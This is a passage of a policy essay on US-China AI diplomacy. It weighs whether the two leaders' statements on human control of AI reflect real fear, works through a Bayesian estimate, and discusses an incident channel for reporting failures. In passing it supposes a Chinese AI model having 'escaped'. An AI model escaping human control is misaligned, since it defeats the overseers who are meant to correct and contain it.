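Each government published its September text knowing that the other would read it, and each can see that the two texts are nearly the same in substance. That is close to a public event, even though the leaders did not sign a joint document. The governments share at least a few levels of belief that AI carries risks worth discussing, and few practical decisions would require more.

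The military understanding is harder to classify. If Xi explicitly accepted Bessent's version in Shenzhen, the understanding is common knowledge between him and Trump. But a Chinese general who relies on Xinhua cannot learn that Xi promised anything about military decisions, while an American general who relies on Bessent may think that China has promised a lot.

The governments could race as fast as possible even if the first two propositions were both common knowledge. A government gives up little by talking and sending warnings, and it has reason to do both whether or not it expects its rival to hold back. A pause depends on the last two propositions, and the governments have said almost nothing to reassure each other about those.

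### Is talk of danger a tactic?

A sceptic would say the statements reveal little about fear, because both governments talk about danger when it suits them. Each has accused the people who give the warnings of working for the other side. Trump was blaming a conspiracy to help China while China's leaders and state-backed media accused Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of "fearmongering" to help the United States. Amodei had called for the two countries to cooperate on regulating AI, but also warned against letting China dominate it.

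Both suspicions make some sense, because a pause could take different forms, and each government seems to have imagined the one that would hurt it most. China would catch up if only American companies paused, while the United States would keep its lead if both countries stopped where they were.

Xi's words give the sceptic some support. In the Chinese account of the September talks, just before his remarks on human control, he says the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other". That sounds like an argument against American chip controls. Xi also gives up nothing by calling for human control, and doing so makes China look responsible compared with an American president who resists guardrails.

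Repeated calls for human control add little evidence that Xi fears losing control of AI. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that he does, and that he would be 95 per cent likely to call for human control if he had this fear and 80 per cent likely if he didn't. One speech should raise Washington's estimate to 44 per cent. Three speeches would raise it to 53 per cent if each call were decided on separately, but it should stay at about 44 per cent if his officials are reusing an approved phrase.

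The sceptical reading has weaknesses too. If Xi were using fear to slow the Americans down, he would presumably ask them to slow down, but in the official accounts of the September and November meetings he asks only for dialogue, coordination and the prevention of misuse. The Center for American Progress also points out that a rogue AI could threaten the party's hold on power, so he has a selfish reason to mean what he says. Trump calls the danger a conspiracy, so he can hardly be exaggerating it to frighten China. He may instead be hiding his government's fear so that China doesn't expect concessions, and Washington's secret licensing of AI models would fit that explanation.

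Beijing might therefore underestimate American fear because Trump dismisses the danger in public, while Washington discounts Chinese fear because Xi risks little by voicing it. Both governments could be afraid and still each conclude that the other was not, even if neither had lied.

Officials who suspect each other can still do some useful things. In Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), a speaker named Edelman says that the unofficial Brookings-Tsinghua talks have taken place in a context "not of mutual trust, but of mutual interest". The incident channel could work on the same basis, because Washington would want to know if a Chinese model had escaped, whatever it thought of Xi's speeches. It would also have some reason to believe the report, since Beijing would be admitting a failure.
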